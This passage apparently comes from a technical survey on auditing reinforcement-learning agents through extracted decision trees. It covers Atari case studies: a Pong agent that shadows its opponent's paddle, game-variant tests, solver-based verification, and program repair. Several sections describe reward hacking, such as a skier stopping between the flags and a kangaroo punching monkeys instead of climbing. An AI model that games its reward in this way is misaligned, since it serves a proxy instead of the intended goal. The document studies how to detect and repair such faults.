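This directly tests whether a person can compute the next action, but it has little to do with finding faults. The features are 16 unnamed numbers produced by a neural network. In one question, feature 12 is 6,893, feature 4 is 765 and feature 2 is 6,188. A participant following the tree in the SILVER paper checks that these are below 14,173, 2,305 and 6,695, and answers "action 7". Anyone who can compare numbers can get this right without knowing whether the rule is sensible. The checklist fails at its third step because nobody can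 say why the task would need feature 12.

The larger study also seems to contain a mix-up. *ReShap* presents the four questions as based on its own MsPacman tree, but that tree starts with a test on feature 13, which none of the questions mention. The values in the questions fit the older SILVER tree. If participants saw that tree, their answers are not evidence about the trees that *ReShap* produces.

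None of these three studies asked participants to find a fault. A more useful experiment would plant a fault, for example by reversing a single comparison, and give the altered program to half of the readers and the correct program to the rest. If 80% of readers report a fault in the altered program but 60% also report one in the correct program, a report is only weak evidence of a fault.

### Language models as readers

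A language model could do the tedious parts of the checklist, since it can process a thousand-line tree without tiring. The INSIGHT system used one to explain its learned formulas. Kohler and colleagues object that such explanations probably come from information about the game in the model's training data rather than from the formulas themselves. A model trained on many descriptions of Pong can produce the explanation that the paddle follows the ball without using the formula.

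The same weakness affects programs that a language model writes from recordings. But the objection dates from 2024. Language models can now write whole controllers, as described earlier, so they can follow a short if-else program. They may still fill gaps with background knowledge when the program is long or its variables have no names.

*ReShap* gives an example from MsPacman. The model is instructed to trace the path through the tree and then translate the numbers into a reason that fits the game. The trace is correct: feature 13 is above its threshold, features 7 and 11 are below theirs, and the tree returns action 7. The model's explanation includes no invented story about ghosts, but it describes the state as one the agent treats as a high-certainty case. This is based on the agent choosing action 7 in 99.7% of the recorded states at that leaf. That figure measures how consistent the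 agent's choices were across those states, and the agent might have given action 7 a probability of only 51% in each of them.

An auditor can catch many such errors automatically. If the model has to give each rule as a variable, a direction, a threshold and an action, a short script can compare the explanation with the program. The script should flag every variable that appears in only one of the two and every comparison whose direction is reversed in the explanation.

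The auditor can also test the model's explanations by reversing one comparison in the program, or replacing all the names with neutral labels, and asking for a new explanation. If the paddle now moves away from the ball but the model still writes that the paddle follows it, the explanation describes the game rather than the code. Testing several programs with planted faults and some unaltered ones gives a rough detection rate and false-alarm rate for the model on programs of that size.

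Finally, the auditor can give a second model only the explanation, ask it to reconstruct the program, and run both versions on the recorded states. The states where they disagree show which rules the explanation left out or got wrong. This is practical for a handful of programs. Kohler and colleagues considered scoring programs by having a language model explain them, as Bashir, Bowling and Lelis had proposed, but decided it would take too long for their large comparison.

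## A worked audit of a Pong agent that watched its opponent

In Pong, the agent's paddle is on the right of the screen and the built-in opponent's is on the left. A side scores a point when the other misses the ball, and the first to reach 21 wins, so scores run from −21 to 21. Delfosse and colleagues trained object-based agents, called SCoBots, which averaged 17.2, and agents that play from pixels, which averaged 16.4. Their reference score for a human player is 14.6, and random moves score −20.7. The researchers found a fault only when they read a SCoBot's decision tree, because it did not show in these scores.

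### The test on the two paddles

At the moment of play that Delfosse and colleagues use as their example, the tree picks a move from the vertical distance between the two paddles. They concluded that the agent largely ignores the ball. With y counting downward, a simplified version of such a rule would be:

```
if player.y - enemy.y > 0:
    return "UP"
```

An auditor who asks why the task would need each test should question this one. The opponent's position might help the agent aim a shot, but the agent first has to reach the ball, and this rule only keeps its paddle level with the opponent's.

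The rule works because the game moves the opponent's paddle up or down toward the ball, so the paddle is usually about where the ball was a moment earlier. The researchers had a random player play for 100,000 frames and recorded the heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle every 10 frames. The Pearson correlation, which is 100% when two quantities lie exactly on a rising straight line, was 99.6%. The Spearman correlation, which compares only their rank order, was 99.5%.

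A rough calculation shows what this means on the screen. If two quantities have the same standard deviation σ and a correlation of r, the standard deviation of their difference is

σ · √(2(1 − r))

If heights are spread evenly over the paddle's 156-pixel range, their standard deviation is about 45 pixels. With r = 0.996, the difference between the ball's height and the opponent's then has a standard deviation of about 4 pixels. The agent's paddle is 16 pixels tall, so its centre can be 8 pixels above or below the ball and the paddle will still touch it. An agent that copied the opponent's height would therefore return most balls without using the ball's height.

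These correlations come from games against a random player. A skilled agent wins points with shots that the opponent can't reach, so the two heights must separate more often in its games. But this happens mainly while the ball is moving away from the agent, when its own paddle's position hardly matters. When the ball is coming back, the opponent has just hit it, so the shortcut probably works best while the agent is positioning its paddle for the return.

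Delfosse and colleagues point out that the ball flickers on the screen, which may make the opponent's paddle a more reliable cue than the ball. This is a good explanation for agents that play from pixels, but it is less convincing for the SCoBots, which got object positions from the game's memory, where flicker should matter much less.

### Why the importance maps looked reassuring

One way to make an importance map is to disturb one small patch of the picture at a time and measure how much the network's output changes. Delfosse and colleagues' maps for their pixel agents highlighted the ball and both paddles. The obvious interpretation is that the agent tracks the ball, positions its own paddle and aims past the opponent.

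The same map would fit an agent that takes the height from the opponent's paddle and only the timing from the ball. The map correctly highlighted the opponent's paddle, but a reader who knows Pong will assume that the agent has a sensible use for it. A project page from TU Darmstadt, the researchers' university, sums this up as "Heatmaps are not enough".

Maps of other Pong agents look quite different. *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (2017) examined an agent that beat the built-in opponent more than 95% of the time. After watching it play, the researchers thought it lured the opponent to the bottom of the screen and then shot at the top. But the map highlighted little besides the agent's own paddle, "not even the ball". They suggested that the agent was exploiting the game's determinism, meaning that the same moves always led to the same result.

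In *Confounding Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), however, the maps did expose the problem. They showed a Pong agent attending to the scoreboard and the opponent's paddle, and the researchers recognised that neither is needed to win. The stage of training matters too. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) followed agents through training on custom versions of Pong. The agents attended first to the displayed scores, then to the ball, then to the opponent's paddle, and only late in training to their own.

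Some of these differences are probably real differences between agents, so an importance map can give an auditor good reason to suspect an object. The tree suggested something more specific, that the agent compares its own height with the opponent's, and this predicts what should happen if the opponent stops following the ball.

### Two changes to the game

The tree came from a small network that receives object positions. The pixel agents are separate networks with a different kind of input, so the tree is not evidence about them. Any claim that they share the fault needs evidence from intervention tests.

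For the hidden-opponent test, Delfosse and colleagues made the opponent invisible but left it playing as usual. The SCoBots and the pixel agents both fell to the level of random play. For the SCoBots, this only confirmed what the tree already showed, because the tree chooses their moves. The result was new for the pixel agents, and it held for those trained with PPO and with DQN.

In the lazy-opponent test, the opponent stays visible but stops moving after it returns the ball. As Blüml and colleagues describe it, one cell of the game's memory holds the ball's horizontal speed, which is positive when the ball is moving toward the agent. As long as it is positive, the software keeps overwriting the opponent's vertical position with its previous value. The opponent stands still until the agent hits the ball back, and then has to catch up. An agent that watches the ball should find this version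 easier.

Blüml and colleagues ran it on a wide range of agents that had trained only on ordinary Pong:

| Player | Ordinary Pong | Lazy opponent |
|---|---|---|
| DQN | 19 | −15 |
| MDQN | 20 | −16 |
| i-DQN | 19 | −18 |
| C51 | 5 | −13 |
| PPO | 18 | −15 |
| IMPALA | 9 | 6 |
| PPO with object masks | 18 | 12 |
| PPO with binary masks | 19 | 12 |
| People | −15 | −12 |
| Random moves | −21 | −21 |

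The first six agents play from pixels, and five of them went from winning to losing badly. IMPALA's score fell by only 3 points, and the uncertainty ranges for its two scores overlap, so the shortcut is common among pixel agents but not universal.

The two agents with masks see a picture of only the objects, with the background removed. They can still see the opponent and learned with the same algorithm as the PPO agent, but they lost 6 or 7 points while the PPO agent lost 33. The form of the input may therefore affect whether an agent picks up the shortcut. But the agents with masks also trained for 40 million frames instead of 200 million, which could be part of the reason.

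### Whether the scores prove the shortcut

A pixel agent in the hidden-opponent test gets a picture it never saw in training. It might play badly because it needs the opponent's height, or because the missing paddle disrupts the network in some other way. Blüml and colleagues also tested agents in Boxing, where they changed the colour of the agent's own boxer to red and left the rules alone. The PPO agent's score fell from 99 to −1, and all the other pixel agents also ended up below zero. Since a colour change alone can cause a collapse, a collapse after an object vanishes is weak evidence that the agent was following any particular rule.

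The lazy-opponent test is cleaner because it changes only the relation between the ball and the opponent, which is what the suspected rule depends on. Every object still looks normal and stays in its usual range. Blüml and colleagues prefer variants that people find easier, because a drop in performance on a harder variant might only show that an agent adapts badly.

Even so, the test has two weaknesses. First, an opponent that stands still while the ball crosses the screen is also unfamiliar, especially to an agent whose four-frame input shows that the paddle isn't moving. Second, the score doesn't show where the agent's paddle went. The paddle should settle at the height where the opponent stopped if the agent is copying the opponent, but it could be anywhere if the network is merely responding badly to unfamiliar input. An auditor could check this in a few minutes by using the recordings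 to plot the agent's height against the opponent's and the ball's.

### When the tree names the wrong cue

The tree may also be wrong, because the ball and the opponent move together so closely. Even if a network steers entirely by the ball, a test on either distance predicts its moves almost equally well, and a handful of states can decide which test CART keeps.

The opponent's paddle trails the ball. If the network responds to where the ball was a moment ago, the paddle's position may predict the network's moves better than the ball's current position does. The tree would then split on the paddle's position, even though the network doesn't use it.

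Programs extracted from Pong agents use different cues. The one that Kohler and colleagues extracted with INTERPRETER has six tests. Three compare the agent's paddle with the ball, and only one uses the opponent's height. A rule list that they showed to practitioners in their user study uses the ball in some conditions and the opponent in others. These programs came from different networks, and we can't tell from the programs alone whether the networks relied on different cues or the fitting procedures chose differently between two nearly identical variables.

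### Pulling the ball and the opponent apart

The most direct test is to put the ball and the opponent at different heights and ask the original agent for its move. Each row of this table is one such question, with heights in pixels from the top of the screen:

| Own paddle | Ball | Opponent | If it follows the ball | If it follows the opponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 60 | 60 | up | up |
| 100 | 60 | 140 | up | down |
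| 100 | 140 | 60 | down | up |
| 100 | 60 | 100 | up | stay |

In almost all ordinary play, as in the top row, both rules give the same answer. They give different answers in the other rows.

An auditor can create these states by writing the positions into the game's memory, as HackAtari does. For a pixel agent, the auditor has to prepare four consecutive frames with the ball on a believable path. The ball should be approaching the agent, since it may do almost anything while the ball is moving away.

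Suppose the auditor prepares 500 states in which the two rules disagree. If the agent makes the opponent-following move in 470 of them, it steers by the opponent. This result would also answer the objection about strange pictures, because a network that was merely disrupted by them would be unlikely to match one rule so consistently. If each rule matches about half of the moves, the agent may be using both cues, perhaps following the opponent while the ball is far away and the ball once it is close. Sorting the moves by the ball's distance would show whether it does.

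Neither Delfosse and colleagues nor Blüml and colleagues report such a test, so it is still an inference that most pixel agents rely on the opponent's position. The inference is strong, since five agents trained with different algorithms all collapsed when the opponent stopped following the ball. But an auditor should still run the test on the agent being audited before reporting the shortcut as a fact.

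### Repairing the agent and repairing the program

Delfosse and colleagues repaired their SCoBots by deleting the opponent from the list of objects and training again. The new agents scored 17.5 in ordinary Pong, compared with 17.2 before, which shows that an agent can play just as well without knowing the opponent's position. According to the researchers, it can win by hitting steep shots that the opponent struggles to catch. The new agents could also play with the opponent hidden, but this was guaranteed because they never receive its position.

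They removed colours and several relations at the same time, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the opponent. Training took about 5 hours and 40 minutes, two hours less than with the full list.

Kohler and colleagues repaired their extracted program by hand. This is the part that used the opponent (in Pong, "LEFT" moves the paddle down and "RIGHT" moves it up):

```
if Ball.x <= 0.05:
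    if Enemy.y <= 0.25: return "LEFT"
    else: return "RIGHT"
```

Their only change was to replace `Enemy.y` with `Ball.y`. The edited program played ordinary Pong about as well as before, as one would expect, because the two variables are nearly the same there. Its score no longer dropped against the lazy opponent, which is the real evidence that the edit worked. This result also shows that a single test out of six was enough to make the program fail, so an auditor can't dismiss a suspicious cue just because it appears only once.

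The edit takes seconds and needs no retraining, which Kohler and colleagues rightly present as an advantage. But it repairs only the program. If the network stays in use, it will keep making the same moves until someone retrains it or replaces it with the program.

The edit can still help diagnose the network. The auditor can record the original agent against the lazy opponent and measure how well both versions of the program predict its moves. If the unedited version predicts them better, the agent uses the opponent's height in that situation. If the edited version predicts them better, the network was using the ball instead, and the fitting introduced `Enemy.y` into the program.

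Retraining can also fix a pixel agent, even though it has no list of input objects to delete from. *Confounding Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning* covered up the misleading areas of the picture, and its agent learned to track the ball and place its shots in the corners, where the opponent can't return them. Delfosse and colleagues instead gave a SCoBot an added reward for keeping the paddle close to the ball. The reward was meant mainly to speed up learning, and with it a beginner hit a winning shot about every 820 steps instead of every 2,230. They observed that the resulting agents didn't rely on the opponent either, but give no scores for this.

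### Changing the game without a program

The lazy opponent is one of more than 224 variants in HackAtari, a software package that edits an Atari game's memory while it runs. The games' source code is not public, so this is the only practical way to change their rules. *HackAtari* (2024), the first paper on the package, claimed that people need no retraining for such variants. Blüml and colleagues tested this a year later, in the study whose main results appeared at the start. They ran agents on 17 games and 32 variants, with 30 episodes for each combination.

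Every type of agent did worse on average on the variants. The SCoBots had the smallest drop, about 20%. IMPALA lost a lot, but its average stayed above that of expert human players. Colour changes barely affected the agents that work from objects, but most gameplay changes still caused them serious trouble. In Freeway, the road-crossing game, both agents with masks scored 33 with moving traffic and 0 when all the cars stood still.

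The comparison with people used data from 128 of the 160 participants who completed the study. They practised for 10 to 15 minutes, then played the original game for 15 minutes and the variant for another 15. Scores in some games rose about fivefold, from 460 to 2,431 in Kangaroo without the dangers and from 1,373 to 7,540 in Frostbite with ice floes that don't move. Everyone played the variant last, but the extra 15 minutes of practice are unlikely to explain such large increases.

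The evidence for Pong is much weaker. Only about eight or nine people played each game. Their Pong score improved from −15.2 to −12.2 against the lazy opponent, but the uncertainty ranges for the two scores overlap almost completely. They also lost most of the points in both versions. The better reason to regard the lazy opponent as a simplification is that an opponent that stops moving is easier to beat.

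Changing the game is a strong approach because it needs no feature list, and nobody has to extract or read a program. Blüml and colleagues downloaded most of their agents from public collections and found weaknesses in all of them. Changing the game may be the only practical test for a large pixel network that no small tree can imitate.

The auditor still has to work out which cue caused a drop, and a simple guess can be misleading. In Freeway, a rule such as "the agent needs moving cars" cannot explain the scores of either the PPO agent or IMPALA. The PPO agent's score fell from 31 to 8 when all the cars were stopped, but it scored 39 in another variant that also stops the cars, apparently at the edge of the screen. IMPALA did the opposite, scoring 35 in the first variant and 11 in the second.

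The auditor also has to choose the right change to test. Delfosse and colleagues tested their agents with a hidden opponent and a lazy one because the opponent's paddle appeared in the tree. Without that clue, an auditor might have changed the colours, the ball's speed or the size of the paddles, and the agent could have passed every test while still relying on the shortcut.

When a variant causes an unexplained drop in performance, the auditor can also record the agent in that variant and extract a new program from the recordings. Against a lazy opponent, the ball and the opponent's paddle are often at different heights, so a tree that uses the wrong one will no longer match the agent's moves.

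## Exploited rewards and what a repair changes

The reward in Pong was sound, but the agents followed the opponent instead of the ball. In Kangaroo and Seaquest, the reward itself is the problem, because the agents earn points in ways that have little to do with the purpose of the game.

### Punching monkeys in Kangaroo

The player is a mother kangaroo who starts on the bottom floor, while monkeys hold her joey on the top floor. Blüml and colleagues write that she earns points by punching monkeys, picking up fruit and reaching the joey. *HackAtari* reports that fighting monkeys leads to scores 4.5 times higher than pursuing the goal in the manual. Delfosse and colleagues found that agents tend to stay on the bottom floor and punch.

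The SCoBots averaged 2,777 points, close to the human reference player's 3,035 and compared with 52 for random moves, but they did not complete the level.

Kohler and colleagues extracted programs with 16 nodes and ranked the features by importance. The joey was not among the most important features, and when the researchers watched the agents play, they saw the agents fighting monkeys. The joey's absence was only a hint that the agents were not climbing to it. The floors and ladders never move, so a program could reach the joey using only the kangaroo's coordinates. The recordings are better evidence because they show whether the kangaroo ever leaves the bottom floor.

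The reason the agents stay there is less clear. Climbing is harder than punching and earns fewer points, so they might fail to learn it even if punching earned nothing. According to *HackAtari*, agents do learn to reach the joey in a variant without monkeys, but that variant removes the danger along with the points. *JAXtari* (2026), a faster and more easily modified version of the Atari games, includes a variant that keeps the monkeys and gives a negative reward for punching them. If agents trained on that variant climbed, the points for punching probably kept the original agents from climbing.

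### Divers who never reach the surface

The Seaquest manual tells the player to retrieve as many divers as possible. According to Kohler and colleagues, the game gives points for killing enemies but not for each diver the submarine brings up. Nearly all of the extracted program's outcomes fire a missile, which fits this reward well. The original agent saved at least one diver in only 18.6% of runs.

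In this game the low score was some warning, since the SCoBots averaged 1,055 points and the human reference player 20,182. But the score doesn't show that the problem involves the divers, and an engineer could have raised the score by training the agent to shoot better.

Kohler and colleagues repaired the program by adding one line at the top:

```
if diver_0.x > 0: return "UP"
```

The condition presumably means that a diver is on board. With this line, the program saved at least one diver in 98.5% of runs.

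The edit has side effects that are easy to see in the code. The new line comes before every other rule, so the submarine heads straight up whenever the condition holds, without shooting or dodging. It also goes up after collecting a single diver. Bringing one diver to safety is enough for a run to count as a success, but the manual asks for as many as possible. A more careful rule would check for sharks overhead and wait for more divers if there was enough oxygen.

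As with the Pong program, editing this program does not change the original network, which still leaves the divers on board in most runs. The edited program also describes the network less accurately, so the auditor should keep an unedited copy as evidence.

### Paying the kangaroo to climb

For Kangaroo, Delfosse and colleagues changed the reward and trained new agents. They paid the agent for following the zigzag route to the joey. In this simplified version of their code, floor 0 is the top floor and floor 3 the bottom one, while `dx` and `dy` are the pixels moved right and down since the last step:

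```
if floor % 2 == 0: reward = -dx
else:              reward = dx
reward -= dy / 5
```

On the bottom floor, moving 10 pixels to the right earns 10 points and moving back loses them. Climbing 10 pixels earns 2 points. Agents trained with this addition scored 100% on level completion and averaged 4,050 points in the game, more than the agents that punched. Even if fighting earns 4.5 times as much, the earlier agents had probably not learned to do it very well, and their scores varied widely.

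The added reward may not explain all of the change in behaviour. Delfosse and colleagues also removed several features and 10 of the 18 actions, including every action that combines a punch with a movement. An agent that can't punch while walking may be less likely to fight.

The new reward seems to have a loophole too. The code gives no reward or penalty just after the kangaroo loses a life, so an agent could climb halfway, die, restart at the bottom and earn the same climbing reward again. The limited number of lives keeps the gain small, but an auditor should read the code of a new reward as critically as the extracted program.

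*Boosting deep Reinforcement Learning using pretraining with Logical Options* (2026) instead gives each skill its own reward. One agent practises climbing and gets 20 points for reaching certain positions, while another practises fighting. This makes it more likely that an agent learns to climb at all. But if training then continued on the game's own score, punching would still earn more points, and the old behaviour could return.

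### The skier who stopped between the flags

Skiing shows how a repair can introduce a faulty reward. The player must ski downhill quickly and pass between pairs of flags. The game subtracts 3 to 7 points per step for the time taken, and scores the flags only at the end. This reward represents the task fairly, but the flag score comes too late to learn from. Delfosse and colleagues used a discount factor of 0.99, so a reward 500 steps away counts for 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7%, of its value. Their unguided agents averaged −23,004 points, worse than the −17,098 from random moves.

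The researchers first added a reward at every step based on the skier's horizontal distance to the next two flags. The agent learned to stop between them. Suppose the added reward there is 10 points a step. The game itself deducts 3 to 7 points a step, so the agent still gains points at each step and gets the most reward by never leaving.

Delfosse and colleagues then added a reward for downhill speed, which a stationary skier cannot collect. The resulting agents averaged −6,530, compared with −4,336 for the human player. The researchers call this human-level, though it is about 83% of the way from random play to the human score.

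Their combined formula also pays for the change in distance since the previous step, not for the distance itself. The difference matters because changes cancel out. If Φ(s) measures progress in state s and each step pays the increase in Φ, the total over a run of T steps without discounting is

Σ [Φ(sₜ₊₁) − Φ(sₜ)] = Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

Standing still or pacing back and forth adds nothing to the total reward. In the corridor with the coin, subtracting 1 point for every step away from the coin would have removed the gain from pacing.

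Rewarding progress can still fail when the agent has to move away from the goal first, as the car in MountainCar does. *Same Fix, Different Weights* (2026) describes a MountainCar policy that earned 10 points in training for each unit of progress to the right. The policy learned to push right on every step, and the car never reached the flag in 1,024 episodes.

Rewards that are learned rather than written by hand can have the same fault as the first Skiing reward. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) discusses an agent in Montezuma's Revenge that had to use a ladder to get a key. The learned reward was high in states from which success was likely, so the agent stayed on the top rung indefinitely. Taking the key would have ended the game and stopped the rewards.

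A designer can reduce the guesswork by showing people pairs of runs and asking which they prefer. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) keeps the hand-written reward and learns a correction to it from such preferences. The method uses a trusted reference policy to help find the steps where the reward is wrong, and tries to correct only those where the reward is too high. In simulations of traffic, pandemic rules and insulin dosing, this worked better than learning a whole reward from scratch and needed fewer preferences. The method seems well suited to Kangaroo, where the reward for punches is too high, but it may suit Seaquest less well because the reward for saving divers is missing.

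### Editing robot controllers

The most detailed work on editing extracted trees concerns robots that drive among people and obstacles. In *MSVIPER*, Roth, Liang and colleagues (2022) extended VIPER by recording the network in several environments instead of one. They then changed individual nodes of the trees to remove two common faults, *freezing* (stopping in front of an obstacle and staying there) and *oscillating* (repeatedly turning left and right).

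These trees are too large to read in full. They have up to 1,429 nodes and use 213 features, mostly the cells of a grid that shows where the sensors detect obstacles. Roth and colleagues therefore wrote a search procedure for each fault. For freezing, the procedure looks for leaves that return "stop" when nothing nearby is moving, and replaces "stop" with a turn away from the side with more obstacles. For oscillation, it runs the tree in a simulator, notes which leaves are active while the robot swings from side to side, and slows their movements. If a leaf also covers states without oscillation, the procedure can split it and slow only the part that causes the oscillation.

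Changing 12 of 319 nodes reduced freezing in one tree from 100% of trials to 5%. In another, changing 11 of 1,429 nodes reduced oscillation from 96% to 6%. The gains on rough outdoor ground were much smaller. One edit reduced the vibration measure from 0.53 to 0.48.

These results don't establish that the original networks had the faults. The method's forerunner, which Roth, Liang and Manocha (2021), in *XAI-N*, presented, allows a comparison with the network:

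| | Network | Extracted tree | Edited tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs with oscillation | 100% | 95% | 6% |
| Runs with a crash | 0% | 67% | 4% |
| Average reward per step | 0.226 | −0.276 | 0.241 |

The oscillation came from the network, even though its reward already penalized it. The crashes came from imperfect imitation, since the network never crashed, and slowing the robot down removed most of them. The network never froze either, but another extracted tree froze in 28% of runs until an edit removed the problem. An auditor who had studied only the trees would have wrongly reported that the network crashed and froze.

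A third edit, to a simulated agent that follows a person through a warehouse, shows that fixing one fault can worsen other behaviour. The agent sometimes blocked the person's way. Roth and colleagues changed 381 of the tree's 1,559 nodes, which reduced blocking from 0.7% to zero but lengthened the average path from 9.45 to 17.3. They argue that people may prefer a longer path to a robot that gets in their way. That is reasonable, but the edit changed about a quarter of the tree to fix a rare fault, so its other effects should be checked closely.

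### Deciding whether to accept an edit

*Kintsugi* (2026) repairs agents that follow an executable set of rules, and accepts an edit only if it improves the faulty case without making a set of protected cases worse. In one household simulation, the agent carried an object to a closed container but failed to put it inside. The accepted repair added a rule to open the container first. Rejected edits stay in a log, so a later reader can see what was tried. For Seaquest, the faulty case would be a run in which the agent fails to bring up a diver, and the protected cases might include a shark overhead and a nearly empty oxygen tank.

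A limit on lost return, like the one Ringer and Tokic use for pruning, could reject a good repair when the reward is faulty. For example, a Kangaroo program that stops punching monkeys might earn a much lower return.

A language model can propose the edits, but it should not also control the test. In *When Aggregate Alignment Misleads* (2026), an agent edits a table of decisions using a summary of which actions the table chooses too often or too rarely, compared with a benchmark policy. The agent cannot alter the simulator, the reward or the metrics, and a separate audit uses cases the agent has not seen. Any comparison of totals can mislead. For example, two submarines may both surface in 30% of states, one when its tank is low and the other when its tank is full.

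### What to do with the network

Once the auditor has confirmed a fault in the original network, the network's owner has to change the deployed policy. One option is a guard, a short rule that overrides the network in certain states. The added line in Seaquest could serve as a guard that moves up if a diver is on board and otherwise uses the network's action. This keeps the network's skill, but it will also take the network into states that were rare in training, such as being at the surface with no divers left. The 98.5% success rate is for the edited program, so the owner would have to measure the guarded network separately.

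Retraining with a better reward can remove the cause, but the new policy may have new faults, as the skier's did. The owner also needs the training software and enough computing time. A guided Kangaroo agent took only about six hours to train, but Roth and colleagues designed their edits for cases where retraining is too expensive or no longer possible.

Editing the network's weights would avoid both retraining and a separate guard. *Same Fix, Different Weights* asked the language model Claude to try this for the MountainCar policy and for a LunarLander policy that hovered without landing. Claude had to diagnose each fault and write the changes in a single reply, with no tools and no chance to test them. An edit that fixes the fault can also change how the network behaves in other states, so the owner has to audit it again, as with a retrained network.

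The last option is to run the extracted program in place of the network. In Roth and colleagues' obstacle course, the tree did about as well as the network, earning 0.30 per step against 0.29. In their harder task of finding and following a person, the tree earned only 0.19 against the network's 0.464. But a solver can check the extracted policy in every case the program allows. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* used this to prove that a tree for a toy version of Pong never loses.

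## Searching the program for failures with a solver

A person reading a program judges its rules one at a time, but some failures come from a long sequence of moves in which every rule looks sensible. A solver can search all such sequences at once if both the program and the game can be written as simple arithmetic. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* gives the clearest example, using a toy version of Pong.

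### Toy Pong as a set of inequalities

In this game a wall replaces the opponent. A ball bounces around a box 30 units wide and 20 units high without losing speed, and the player slides an 8-unit-long paddle along the bottom. Missing the ball ends the game. The state consists of the ball's position (x, y), its velocity (vx, vy) and the paddle's position xp. The player can move left, move right or stay.

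The player must never miss the ball, in a game of any length. The researchers reduced this requirement to a question about 40 steps. They assumed that the ball's vertical speed is at least 1, so a ball falling from the upper half of the box reaches the bottom within 20 steps. If the player always returns such a ball, wherever the paddle is when the ball starts to fall, the ball rises to the ceiling and falls from the upper half again, so the same argument covers the next round.

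The tree and the game translate into linear rules. Each leaf applies in a region bounded by inequalities, and within that region the next state is a linear function of the current one. Suppose, for illustration, that the paddle moves one unit per step and that one leaf returns "right" when the ball is beyond 15 and the paddle is at 12 or less. While the ball is clear of the walls, that leaf becomes:

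```
if x > 15 and xp <= 12:
    next x  = x + vx
    next y  = y + vy
    next xp = xp + 1
```

Bounces add cases in which vx or vy changes sign. The researchers wrote out all these rules for every step and asked Z3, a widely used solver, whether there are starting values for which the ball falls from the upper half, obeys the rules, and is not moving upward again within 40 steps. Any such values are a counterexample. If there are none, the requirement is proved for all of the infinitely many possible starts.

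The extracted tree has 31 nodes, 16 of them leaves, so 40 steps allow 16⁴⁰ sequences of leaves, or about 10⁴⁸. A solver of this type picks leaves for some of the steps and checks whether the resulting inequalities have a solution. If they contradict each other, it rules out every sequence that contains the same contradiction, so it doesn't have to try the sequences one by one. Each of these checks took just under 5 seconds.

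### A counterexample that the network did not share

The network had earned the maximum score in 50 test games, and the tree also played perfectly. Fifty perfect games don't rule out occasional losses, because a policy that loses 6% of its games has about a 5% chance of winning 50 in a row. Z3 found a start from which the tree can lose. When the ball begins near the edge of the screen, the paddle oscillates and may miss it.

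A paddle oscillates when a step left takes it across a threshold to where the tree returns "right", and a step right takes it back to where the tree returns "left". Each rule can be reasonable for its own region, so reading the tree would probably not have revealed the problem.

The researchers found two repairs by studying the counterexample. They noticed a region where the tree chose a clearly poor action, so the first repair added a test at the top of the tree that returns a safer action there. The second instead lengthened the paddle from 8 units to 9. They ran Z3 again after each repair, and it proved that the player never loses.

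The researchers write in a footnote that the original network did not have this counterexample and that they cannot know whether it has others. Imperfect imitation introduced the oscillation into the tree. The footnote matters more to an auditor than the proof does, because the proof covers only the tree, either the repaired tree in the original game or the original tree in a game with a longer paddle. The network could still lose from a start that nobody has tried.

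The auditor therefore needs to check each counterexample on the original agent, which takes a single run from the same starting state. If the agent fails too, the auditor has confirmed the flaw and knows exactly how to reproduce it. If it succeeds, the auditor can add the states it visited and the actions it took to the data and fit a new tree, as DAgger does with the states its own programs reach. Adding a test by hand, as the researchers did, improves the controller but doesn't make the tree match the network more closely.

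A solver can also compare programs with each other. Vasic and colleagues list questions such as which inputs produce different outputs from two models, or which input closest to a given one would change a model's output. An auditor who has extracted 20 programs from one agent could use Z3 to find a state where two of them give different outputs, then query the agent in that state. This is an easy way to find situations where the recordings don't determine what the agent would do.

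### Cart-pole and a fault in both tree and network

In cart-pole, the researchers trained a network to move the cart to the right while keeping the pole up. They extracted a decision tree from the network and used Z3 to check whether the pole could tip too far. Z3 took 1.5 seconds to prove that it could not. This narrow result covers only the first ten steps of a 200-step episode, assumes that all four state variables start within 0.05 of zero, and relies on a linear approximation of the physics.

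They also examined *stability*, a stricter requirement from control theory. A controller is stable if the system returns to the goal state and settles there from any start close enough to it. The researchers trained a new network to balance the pole without moving to the right, and the extracted tree again earned a perfect reward. Neither the tree nor the network was stable. The reward depended only on the pole staying above a given height, so a policy could let the cart and pole sway for the whole episode without losing reward.

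Unlike in toy Pong, the network has the fault too. The common cause is the reward, which both policies satisfy perfectly. A program that imitated the network better would have copied its instability more exactly. An auditor should still check the network separately, because a policy trained on a reward that ignores stability isn't necessarily unstable.

To get a stable controller, the researchers had to change the teacher to a classical controller designed for stability. They extracted a tree from it and allowed each leaf to hold a linear formula instead of a fixed action. A different kind of solver then searched for a *Lyapunov function*, which, like an energy, is zero at the goal, positive everywhere else, and always falling. If such a function exists in a region around the goal, every start in that region leads to the goal. The search took 3.9 seconds and covered all starts within 0.03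 of the goal in each variable, using a close approximation of the physics.

### How far a state can move before the action changes

Both proofs need the rules of the environment. Nobody had the rules of Atari Pong in usable form, so the researchers checked *robustness* instead, which depends only on the policy. A policy is robust at a state up to a distance ε if its action stays the same when no feature changes by more than ε. If the largest such ε is small, a slight sensor error can change the action.

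For a decision tree, the calculation is simple. Take this invented fragment, with the ball at 97 and the paddle at 90, so that the tree returns "DOWN":

```
if ball.y > 93:
    if player.y <= 91: return "DOWN"
    return "STAY"
if player.y > 92: return "UP"
return "STAY"
```

The paddle has to move by just over 1 to reach the first "STAY". The ball has to move by 4 and the paddle by just over 2 to reach "UP". Both can change at once, so the distance is the larger change, 4. The last "STAY" is also at distance 4. The smallest distance is 1, so the action is safe against any error of up to 1 unit. The calculation takes one pass over the leaves that return a different action.

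For the 769-node Atari Pong tree, the solver took just under 2.9 seconds on each of five random states, and ε ranged from 0.5 to 2.8. Reluplex, then a leading tool for verifying neural networks, took 12, 136, 641 and 649 seconds on four of the same states and had not finished the fifth after an hour. It also found ε only to within 0.1, compared with 0.00001 for the tree. Reluplex was run on a separate network that takes the same seven features as input, not on the network that the tree imitated.

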